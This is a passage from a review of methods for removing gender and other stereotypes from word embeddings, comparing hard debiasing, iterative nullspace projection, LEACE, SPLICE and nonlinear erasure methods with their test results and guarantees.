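For the first test, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and split them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without seeing any labels. Random clusters would match the words' original lean about half the time. Next, they calculated the share of male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and compared it with the word's original lean. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They repeated this comparison for the 2016 list of occupations. They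 also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original lean of the other 4,000.

| Test | Google's vectors | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters matching the old lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of old lean with share of male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
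| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

They also ran three WEAT comparisons using first names instead of words like "she" and "he", because both methods deal with those words directly. Men's and women's names still differed in their closeness to career and family words, to mathematics and arts words, and to science and arts words. The differences were significant in all three comparisons for both methods, though only barely for science and arts words after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

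A p-value does not show how much of an association is left, and Gonen and Goldberg gave no WEAT scores from before debiasing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, ran the same three comparisons and reported effect sizes:

| Comparison | Word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.82 |
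| Mathematics and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

Hard debiasing nearly eliminated the associations with mathematics and science in GloVe, but the association with careers and family barely changed in both sets. After neutralizing, words like "salary" and "wedding" have no gender component, so their remaining association with men's or women's names must come from other directions. Gender-neutral GloVe did worse than ordinary GloVe on all three comparisons.

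Clustering results vary between studies, so the often quoted figure of 92.5 percent is less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues also clustered 500 male and 500 female words after hard debiasing, and got 74.3 percent for word2vec and 62.1 percent for GloVe. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, got 79.0 percent with 1,500 words from hard-debiased GloVe. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), however, hard debiasing lowered the score by at most 0.6 percentage points in three sets of Dutch vectors. Details such as whether the vectors are scaled to length 1 may explain part of the spread. The nonlinear classifier gives more consistent results, and Dawkins's version reached 94.6 percent on hard-debiased GloVe.

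Gender-neutral GloVe puts the gender information in the last number of each vector. Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they dropped that number before testing the vectors. Dawkins did drop it and still got 85.3 percent for clustering and 99.4 percent for the classifier, so the finding holds.

### Stereotype or shared subject

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues object in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) that the clusters may reflect something other than gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg's examples lend this some support. Their male words include "rookie", "training_camp", "teammates" and "knee_surgery", which belong together because they come from sports reporting. Their female words include "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", although "mums" is gendered by definition and should have been on the list of exceptions.

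A method that scattered the sports words would damage the vectors, so a clustering score of 50 percent is the wrong target. A useful control would test a direction unrelated to gender, such as the difference between "summer" and "winter". One could pick the 500 most extreme words at each end, remove the direction and cluster the words again. If they regrouped just as well, a score of 92.5 percent would be weak evidence about gender in particular. Gonen and Goldberg did not run such a control.

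They also chose their words for extreme bias. The 1,000 words in the clustering test are less than 4 percent of the Google vocabulary they used. The occupations are a fairer sample because nobody picked them for their bias, and hard debiasing achieved more on them. Before hard debiasing, a word's original bias accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its share of male neighbours (a correlation of 0.747), and afterwards it accounted for 37 percent (0.606). For gender-neutral GloVe, the figure only fell from 67 to 63 percent.

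Dawkins tried to isolate the part due to gender with the measure from *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, which is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that are close to it because of gender. For a set of stereotyped occupations and adjectives, this share was 13.7 percent in ordinary GloVe, 8.9 percent after hard debiasing and 11.7 percent in gender-neutral GloVe. By this measure, most neighbours were close for other reasons, even before debiasing. But the measure relies on the gender direction, so it misses any stereotype outside that direction.

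For some uses, it makes no difference whether words cluster because of a stereotype or because they share a subject. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to sort résumés from past decisions that favoured men. Suppose applicants who mentioned softball were often rejected. If the vectors place "softball" near other words that are common in women's résumés, the program can extend the penalty to those words, even if they did not appear in its training data and it is not given the applicant's gender. The classifier experiment is a small version of this. After training on 1,000 words, the classifier sorted 4,000 new ones with 89 percent accuracy.

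That experiment shows what a program could do with the vectors. Dawkins tested a program that used them to decide who "they" referred to in sentences without gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." With ordinary GloVe, the program was right 17.4 percentage points more often when a stereotypically female adjective described someone in a stereotypically female job. The gap was 14.3 points with hard-debiased GloVe and 18.3 with gender-neutral GloVe, so neither method helped much. Some of the gap may come from a second set of vectors in the program, which Dawkins left unchanged.

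Dawkins then retrained the program on additional text with the gendered words swapped. This reduced the gap to 2.4 points with gender-neutral GloVe, although those vectors still had their clusters. With hard-debiased GloVe, the same step widened the gap to 27.0 points. Dawkins suggests that many practical applications may not need vectors free of every cluster, and this evidence seems to support that.

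Gonen and Goldberg showed convincingly that a word's original gender lean can still be recovered after both kinds of debiasing. They did not show how much of what remains is stereotype, and hard debiasing did more to occupation words than "hiding" suggests. The first finding is enough to support their practical warning that nobody should trust these vectors to be gender-neutral.

### Passing one test and failing another

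Researchers soon began to design methods around the clustering test. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so they removed one more direction before hard debiasing. They tried each candidate direction and kept the one that gave the lowest clustering score. The score for 1,000 words of GloVe fell from 62.1 to 55.5 percent, but the effect size for careers and family barely changed, from 1.55 to 1.53. Because they tuned the method using the clustering score, the lower score is weak evidence that the method removes stereotypes in general.

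In *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph (2020) suggested that hard debiasing removes the wrong direction. They collected the 1,000 nearest neighbours each of "he" and "she", found the main direction along which these words vary, and removed it from GloVe. Clustering accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to chance, but a nonlinear classifier still recovered the words' original gender lean 80 percent of the time. For occupations, the correlation between a word's original lean and the lean of its neighbours was still 0.74.

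When they first applied a technique that straightens out curved structures in the space, the classifier also dropped to near chance, at 51.8 percent, but the career and family association was still significant (p = 0.00015). The resulting vectors did better than the originals on ratings of word similarity, with an average correlation of 60.2 against 56.2. Yet a program that used them to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell from 80.9 to 68.5 percent accuracy on one collection, a loss that a word-similarity test would not have revealed, while its accuracy on another collection stayed about the same.

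### Removing one component at a time

The 2026 study by Kresin and colleagues suggests why removing any single direction is not enough. Removing the first principal component nearly eliminated direct bias but not the associations that WEAT measures.

Because the components are at right angles to each other, each additional subtraction can only move a word further from its original position. The steady growth in distortion that Kresin and colleagues report is therefore inevitable, at least when measured as distance. The loss of nearest neighbours is more informative, because small movements could have left the neighbours unchanged.

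In a second experiment, Kresin and colleagues removed each component separately. Removing the first eliminated most of the direct bias, while removing any other had almost no effect on it. WEAT scores stayed fairly stable whichever component was removed, though they should have dropped clearly if the associations lay mainly along one of these components. This stability fits the earlier tests, in which name associations survived. The researchers conclude that the best number of components to remove depends on the vectors and the measure.

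### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, ran its own tests because firms might use word vectors in customer service or financial advice. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) hard-debiased six sets of vectors for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, in that order. Three sets were fixed vectors: GloVe, word2vec and a set from the software library spaCy. They made the other three by feeding single words into BERT, GPT-2 and the sentence model SBERT.

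Debiasing made the analogies worse. The researchers tested each set of vectors with 95 questions and judged the answers themselves. Across all six sets, biased answers rose from 85 out of 570 to 197, and incorrect ones from 226 to 382. Only the answers to the gender questions did not get worse, with 15 biased before debiasing and 14 after. Debiased GPT-2 returned "uncle" for every question with "man" and "woman", and debiased spaCy returned "unemployed" for ten of the 15 questions with "rich" and "poor".

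The repeated answers are probably a side effect of equalizing, which pushes the two words in a pair apart along the bias direction. The sum "invest" − "rich" + "poor" gives a point far out along that direction. Neutral words have no component along it, so the closest word is likely to come from the pairs that defined it. Both "uncle" and "unemployed" come from those pairs. The result is a good reason not to use such vectors for analogies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether neutral words became more stereotyped.

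Dwyer and colleagues tested ten stereotypes with WEAT and reported no significant evidence that the vectors associate men with work and women with family. They suspect that this differs from the 2016 result because they used words like "he" and "she" instead of names. But they counted only positive scores as evidence of a stereotype, and this stereotype probably produced a negative score, which would be a simpler explanation. For word2vec, the gender score was −0.57, with a p-value of 0.996. Their appendix lists the woman's word first in nearly all the gendered pairs, and the work words before the family words. If the test used that order, a negative score means that the women's words were closer to family, and only about 0.4 percent of random divisions would give a score that low.

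The disability test had the same problem. It scored −1.77 for health in word2vec, again with the stereotyped group first. If the groups were in the opposite order, the score would mean that words like "able" and "healthy" are closer to illness than "disabled" and "unhealthy" are. So the pilot probably found both stereotypes but recorded them as absent.

After debiasing, the word2vec score for gender, work and family was −0.006. This near-zero score is weak evidence of success because the test used the same gendered words that had defined the gender direction, and equalizing is designed to make neutral words equally close to both words in a gendered pair. Wang and colleagues used names in a similar comparison and still found an effect size of 1.80 after hard debiasing.

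Direct bias fell close to zero in most cases, as it should by construction. The exceptions were BERT and GPT-2, where the average lean stayed high and sometimes rose. In GPT-2, "quartered" was among the six most extreme words at one end of the scale for all six characteristics, so the directions there can hardly represent gender or age. Removing six directions one after another may also restore some of the bias, because subtracting a direction puts back part of any earlier one that isn't at right angles to it. Dwyer and colleagues mention that the order might matter but did not test other orders.

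For the last measure, they labelled the 5,000 most biased words by which way each had leaned before debiasing, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It labelled each of the remaining 4,000 according to its five nearest neighbours among those 1,000. It was right 92 percent of the time for gender in debiased GloVe, and more than 77 percent of the time for every characteristic in every set. This extends Gonen and Goldberg's result to five more characteristics. It also supports Schröder and colleagues' objection, since the classifier did well even in GPT-2, where the direction seems to have been unrelated to the characteristic. However, GPT-2 is an imperfect control because debiasing had not worked properly there.

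### What to test before calling vectors debiased

- Run WEAT with words that played no part in the debiasing, such as first names. Report effect sizes from before and after, and check for large scores in both directions.
- Record every word's lean before debiasing, then see whether a linear and a nonlinear classifier can recover it afterwards from words they were not trained on.
- Repeat the clustering and classifier tests with a direction unrelated to the stereotype, to find out how much recovery is normal.
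- Look at the neighbours of ordinary occupations as well as the most extreme words, and read some of them to judge whether they share a subject or only a stereotype.
- Do not count a score as evidence if it helped to choose the method or its settings.
- After removing several characteristics, measure all of them again.
- Check for lost meaning with the task the vectors are for, because similarity ratings can miss it. In Sugino and Itoh's Japanese vectors, full removal caused errors in all five subject categories.
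- Test the finished program on people or sentences that differ only in the characteristic.

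## Stronger methods of removal and what they guarantee

Passing a test does not prove that a stereotype is gone, because a different test may still detect it. Several removal methods come with a mathematical proof that can cover every test of a given kind. How useful the proof is depends on which tests it covers and whether real word vectors meet its conditions.

### The debiasing theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave a proof for plain projection. It starts from the table of co-occurrence statistics behind a set of vectors, which has a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Training fits the vectors so that their dot products reproduce this table. If c(man) is the vector for "man" as a neighbour, the entry in the row for a word w and the column for "man" should be w · c(man). The word w counts as unbiased with respect to "woman" and "man" if its entries for the two are equal.

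The debiasing theorem applies to any list of such pairs. The method takes the difference between the two word vectors in each pair, then subtracts from the vector of every word outside the list its projection onto the space these differences span. The new vectors reproduce a table in which all the words outside the list are unbiased with respect to every pair. Projection therefore has the same effect as training, without error, on a text in which the two words in each pair are used alike.

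The proof is short. If training reproduces the table exactly, the gap between the two entries for w is

w · c(woman) − w · c(man) = w · [c(woman) − c(man)]

Under the theorem's assumptions, each word's neighbour vector is its ordinary vector multiplied by a constant λ, so the gap equals λ w · (woman − man). Projection makes w perpendicular to woman − man, so the gap becomes zero.

Real vectors don't meet these conditions. Training does not reproduce the table exactly, as the exaggerated lean of "nurse" showed. Hard debiasing breaks two more conditions. It scales every vector to length 1, which can change the direction of a difference such as woman − man, and then removes only the main direction of its ten pairs.

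Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not cover pairs left off the list. Suppose woman − man is (1, 0, 0) and policewoman − policeman is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Removing the first difference from the word vector (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) leaves (0, 0.5, 0.4). The word's dot product with the second difference falls from 0.54 to 0.30, so more than half of it remains.

The theorem also doesn't cover associations between neutral words. In the imagined unbiased text, "nurse" occurs equally often near "woman" and "man", but it can still occur near "midwife" and "receptionist" almost as often as before. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that their short lists of pairs may be why hard-debiased words still cluster by gender.

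### Removing one classifier after another

Instead of a list of pairs, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It learns a direction a and decides according to the dot product a · x.
2. Subtract from every vector its projection onto a. The dot product is now zero for every word, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
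3. Train a new classifier on the new vectors and remove its direction too. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The vectors for which a classifier's dot product is zero form its nullspace, which gives the method its name.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of the procedure to GloVe vectors for 150,000 words. They labelled words by how much each leaned toward "he" or "she", using the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 with almost no lean. Before the procedure, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. Afterwards it was right 49.3 percent of the time. The words no longer clustered by gender, and the three WEAT comparisons with first names were no longer significant.

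Nonlinear classifiers gave mixed results. The support vector machine with a curved boundary, which had done well against hard debiasing, did no better than chance. But a small neural network still identified which way 85.0 percent of the words had originally leaned. Removal that defeats one nonlinear classifier may therefore not defeat another.

The neighbours of occupation words also changed less than the other scores suggest. The correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and the share of its neighbours that had leaned the same way fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that part of the remaining correlation is harmless, since "chemist" will stay close to other scientific words whether or not those words once leaned male.

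A linear classifier was right 54.4 percent of the time after ten rounds of the iterative method, but 80.7 percent of the time after removal of the ten differences between the gendered pairs from 2016. Those ten differences span roughly the space that the debiasing theorem would remove, so a great deal of gender information lies outside what a hand-written list of pairs captures.

### One projection along the difference of means

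Most of the 35 rounds are unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) average the vectors of the male words and the female words separately, then remove the direction between the two averages. They call this mean projection.

Removing the direction between the two groups' averages works better than removing a support vector machine's direction, because the averages take every word into account. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between the groups, so its direction depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary. The bulk of the two groups can remain apart after that direction is removed, which lets the next classifier separate them.

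A single mean projection brought a linear classifier down to 50.6 percent, which took the iterative method 14 rounds. (With neutral words as a third class, mean projection needs two directions.) The two methods compare as follows on the same GloVe vectors:

| Measure | Iterative method, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old lean recovered by a small neural network | 85.0% | 81.6% |
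| Nearest neighbours changed, random words | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbours changed, first names | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Correlation of old lean with neighbours, occupations | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (0.373 before) | 0.489 | 0.385 |

(The last figure comes from the paper's text. Its summary table prints 0.373, the score of the untouched vectors.)

The iterative method seems to do better on the last row, and it also had lower scores on two of the three WEAT comparisons, perhaps because the extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender. To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, and repeated the experiment 500 times. Agreement with the human ratings rose to 0.478 on average, and the WEAT scores were close to those of the iterative method or closer to zero. Since random directions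 have nothing to do with gender, the improvement must come from having fewer dimensions. This is convincing, and it also shows that WEAT scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the stereotype.

### LEACE and linear guardedness

Why one projection is enough became clear a year later. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked with an exact definition of linear guardedness. A linear predictor computes b + Ax from a vector x, where b and A are fixed numbers. The vectors linearly guard an attribute if no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is one example.)

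They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average vector. By convexity, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss from giving everyone in the group its average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction for the average vector. If women and men have the same average vector m, the predictor can therefore do no better than a constant guess of b + Am for everybody. Conversely, they showed that if the averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use.

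Equal averages also mean zero covariance between the attribute and every number in the vector. If z is 1 for women and 0 for men, then

Cov(xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) × [average of xᵢ among women − average of xᵢ overall]

and this is zero exactly when the averages agree.

Mean projection therefore achieves linear guardedness, but so do many other transformations. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least. It minimizes the average squared distance between old and new vectors, subject to zero covariance with the attribute. The solution is a formula that needs no repeated training:

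r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P keeps only the part of a whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with the attribute. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the group averages. LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of the same difference as mean projection, and only the amount changes.

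Suppose each vector has two numbers, each with average 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The groups differ only in the average of the first number. Mean projection sets the first number to 0, which makes the average squared change 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.6 times the second number, which has the same average in both groups. This is the best linear prediction of the first number from the second, and it reduces the average squared change to 0.64.

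Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of some 400,000 online biographies labeled by gender and by one of 28 professions. A classifier using BERT's vectors identified the profession in 79.3 percent of cases before LEACE and 77.3 percent afterwards, while linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance. In another experiment, on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed the information by erasing 17 dimensions of BERT's vectors, while the iterative method erased 360 without removing all of it.

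### Where the linear guarantee ends

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half the women are at −1 on a line, half are at +1, and all the men are at 0. Both groups average 0, so these values linearly guard gender. But squaring each value gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

Even a simple threshold predicts gender well. Labeling everyone above 0.5 a woman is correct for half the women and all the men, or 75 percent overall. If 99 of 100 women are at +1 and the last is at −99, with 100 men at 0, the averages are still equal, but the same threshold is correct 99.5 percent of the time.

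This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns expected loss rather than the number of correct answers. A classifier that minimizes a convex loss would make a constant guess in both examples, because of the penalty for the women far below zero. A direct search for the best threshold would find it. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding more strictly, by accuracy, and neither example would meet that definition.

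The same distinction matters for fairness. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity, meaning equal average output for every group, among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness. In the first example, a linear predictor's raw score satisfies statistical parity, but the yes-or-no decisions based on it do not, because the threshold labels half the women and none of the men as women.

A guarantee about accuracy is possible, but weak. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing each group's average with its Tukey median, a central point that a few extreme values cannot shift far. They proved that after this projection, every linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the size of the smaller group and d is the number of dimensions. For 7,500 words in each group and 300 dimensions, that is 25 mistakes out of 15,000. They also showed that no single projection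 can guarantee much more than this for every possible set of points. Results on real word vectors are much better than this worst case, as the 50.6 percent shows, but they are experimental and not guaranteed.

### Keeping what a task needs

LEACE keeps the vectors close to their old positions without regard to how they will be used. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that removes all covariance with the unwanted attribute while leaving the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, SPLICE, like LEACE, picks the one that moves the vectors least.

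They also proved that this often makes no difference. If someone trains a new linear classifier on the projected vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights), LEACE, SPLICE and mean projection all lead to the same predictions. In the two-number example, mean projection turns a vector into (0, x₂) and LEACE turns it into (0.6x₂, x₂). Either way x₂ is the only information left, so a new classifier can make the same predictions from both by adjusting its weights.

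The choice does matter when a classifier is regularized or when nobody retrains the program that uses the vectors. It should also matter for cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors as they stand. Holsteg and colleagues tested the case without retraining on Llama, a family of language models from Meta, with prompts about professions. Each profession had two scores, one for its stereotype ("plumber" is male) and one for factual gender ("waitress" is female). The table gives the factor by which one step up each scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no influence:

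| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, although the influence still grew by half in the first model and shrank by almost a third in the second. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when keeping the covariance helps and that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

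### Hiding an attribute from nonlinear predictors

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding an attribute from all nonlinear predictors without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Word vectors presumably don't contain encrypted information, and newer methods have reduced the predictors that researchers have tried to near-chance performance.

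Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for each group, and not just the average. They measure the difference between two groups with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

The function k measures how close two vectors are. It equals exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, on a scale set by σ. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the women at −1 and +1 and the men at 0, with σ = 1, the discrepancy is 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35, even though the two groups have the same average.

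Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes this discrepancy small, and the user decides how many dimensions to keep. It works best after a version of LEACE has dealt with the averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on about 22,000 GloVe vectors, again with labels from the gender direction, against two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM:

| Vectors | Old lean recovered by a neural network | Neighbourhoods kept | Agreement with similarity ratings |
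| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 dimensions | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

A recovery rate of 51.8 percent, where chance is 50, is a great improvement on the 80 to 85 percent after linear methods, but it means losing more than half of the usual 300 dimensions. The neighbourhood score counts half of all the words as each word's neighbours, so unrelated vectors would already score 0.50. A score of 0.76 is therefore only about halfway between random and perfect, and it gives little information about changes to a word's ten closest neighbours. The fall in agreement with human ratings, from 0.70 to 0.64, is easier to interpret and fairly modest.

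The biographies lost more useful information. With 150 dimensions left, a neural network predicted gender correctly 55.9 percent of the time, where chance is 53.5 percent, while accuracy on professions fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. With 50 dimensions left, accuracy fell to 54.1 percent for both gender and profession.

Published results for two methods from 2026 so far cover the vectors of language models and other neural networks, not fixed word vectors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that changes the vectors in many small steps. Each step reduces a measure of statistical dependence on the attribute that also captures nonlinear relationships, and is designed to preserve dependence on the original vectors and, if available, on a task label. With BERT's vectors, Obliviator reduced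 the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to chance on three datasets, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

Akbari and colleagues plot how task accuracy falls as the attribute disappears. When the method could use task labels, erasing race from tweets reduced accuracy in recognizing their sentiment very little. Erasing gender from the biographies reduced accuracy more, though the loss was mild for vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model, when the method could use the profession labels.

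In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) limit the damage a method may do, then compare how much of the attribute each method leaves. Their method assumes that natural vectors occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that an edit does least harm if it stays inside that region. In each round, they use a neural network that predicts the attribute to find the direction that would most change its prediction for each vector. They keep only the part of this direction along which the vector's natural neighbours also vary, and take a small step. They train a new network every eighth round. The strongest version starts by applying LEACE and a second formula that evens out how the groups vary.

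In the biographies, this version reduced the prediction of gender to chance for 12 of 13 language models while losing at most five points of accuracy on professions. Obliviator did so for none. When the limit was one point, this version succeeded for three models and Obliviator again for none. Across all 39 combinations of model and attribute, with a limit of five points, a neural network could still predict the attribute 18.6 points above chance on average after LEACE. The figure was about 10 points for a variant of the new method without the restriction to the natural region, so the restriction does appear to help.

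Calling these results "chance" is a little generous, because Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round by its score on the test data and counted anything within half a point of chance as a success. With 2,400 test biographies, random error alone is about one point. The paper's tables also give different counts for how many of the 39 combinations Obliviator kept within the five-point limit, 13 in one and 39 in the other, though both show it reaching chance on 13. These problems probably don't change the overall ranking. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with one kind of network, not a guarantee.

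### A guarantee against every predictor

Another method from 2026 does offer a qualified guarantee. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector X into an erased vector Z, and a decoder rebuilds X from Z and the attribute C, so Z does not need to contain C. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between Z and C.

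They proved that if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of the attribute C, then Z contains everything in X except the attribute. The proof uses entropy, H, which measures how much information a variable carries. Because Z is independent of C, knowing C reveals nothing about Z, so H(Z) = H(Z | C). Because the rebuilding is perfect, each Z corresponds to exactly one X for a given C, so H(Z | C) = H(X | C). The erased vector Z therefore carries H(X | C), all the information in X that remains once C is known, and no other vector independent of C could carry more.

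The theorem guarantees that nothing else is lost if training succeeds, but it does not guarantee that training succeeds. It also assumes that the rest of the information in X is independent of the attribute, which Simai and colleagues call idealized. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm. On the biographies, their method kept more accuracy on professions than Obliviator at comparable levels of gender leakage, even though it did not use the profession labels.

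The assumption clearly fails for gender and profession, so some loss is unavoidable with any method. In a hypothetical sample, 90 of 100 women are nurses and 10 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for 100 men. If the erased vectors contain no trace of gender, a program that uses only them must answer "nurse" equally often for women and men. If it does so for q people in each group, it is wrong about at least 90 − q women and q − 10 men, a total of 80 of the 200 people. No method can exceed 60 percent accuracy here, even if the original vectors identified every profession correctly. With a split of 60 to 40, the ceiling would be 90 percent.

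Akbari and colleagues use the DeepSeek result to argue that the loss of useful information from erasure reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That seems right for the part of the loss that better vectors avoid, but the rest comes from the data.

### Leakage within a profession

An attribute that is hidden in the whole dataset can still be visible in part of it. Suppose one coordinate of each person's vector is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers in all four groups. The coordinate then has the same distribution for women and men, so no predictor can use it alone to guess gender better than chance. But anyone who also knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from its sign.

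Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this in 2020. For the biographies, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues likewise computed a separate mean projection for each of the 28 professions.

The LEACE experiment shows how much can leak without such a step. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often the classifier recognized the profession of women and of men who had the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was still linearly guarded in the dataset as a whole. Akbari and colleagues found that women and men in the same profession also still formed distinguishable groups after earlier nonlinear methods were applied.

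Hiding gender within each profession is a different goal from hiding it overall, and the two can conflict. If the vectors still identify nurses, and 90 percent of nurses are women, anyone can guess a nurse's gender with 90 percent accuracy, even if nothing else in the vectors distinguishes female nurses from male ones. A program that sorts applicants for a nursing job needs gender hidden within the profession, but that is not enough for a program that should not infer gender at all.

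### Editing the training text

The debiasing theorem compares projection with training on an unbiased text. Anyone who has the corpus can also edit it and train new vectors. The simplest edit is to add a copy of the corpus in which "he" becomes "she", "mother" becomes "father" and so on.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, instead swap the words in a random half of the documents, which avoids duplicating the corpus. They also swap women's first names with men's names that are about as common and as strongly gendered, so the method covers many more words than a list of pronouns and family terms. With names included, words that had leaned toward the same gender clustered together much less, which projection had not achieved. Swapping affects every sentence in which a name appears, so it can weaken associations that no single direction captures. The drawbacks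 are that the embeddings must be retrained and that some sentences become odd, such as ones about pregnant men.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) traces bias back to particular documents. It estimates, without retraining each time, how deleting a given document would change the WEAT score of a set of GloVe vectors. The estimates closely matched the results of retraining on Wikipedia and New York Times text. An editor could use them to find the articles that contribute most to a score. But deleting those articles would lower the score almost by design, so one would need a different test to know whether the stereotype had weakened.

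## Removing ethnic and religious stereotypes

Most of the results so far concern gender, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed strong racial stereotypes in Google's vectors. They subtracted the vector for "whites" from the vector for "minorities" and projected occupation words onto the difference. Parliamentarian, advocate, deputy, chancellor, legislator and lawyer were closest to the "whites" end, and butler, footballer, socialite and crooner were closest to the "minorities" end. They left measuring and removing these biases for future work.

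This ranking depends on one pair of words, and no crowd workers rated it. Even for gender, where the pairs are much cleaner, a single pair gave unreliable scores for individual occupations.

### Why the gender method does not carry over

Hard debiasing relies on pairs like "she" and "he", whose main difference is gender. Few pairs differ only in ethnicity. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so the difference between their vectors partly reflects their use in describing things like paint and clothes. "Caucasian" avoids that problem but is more formal than "black", and there are no ethnic counterparts to "mother" and "father". Religious words are easier to match, since "church", "mosque" and "synagogue" have similar roles, but they represent three religions and a single direction can contrast only two.

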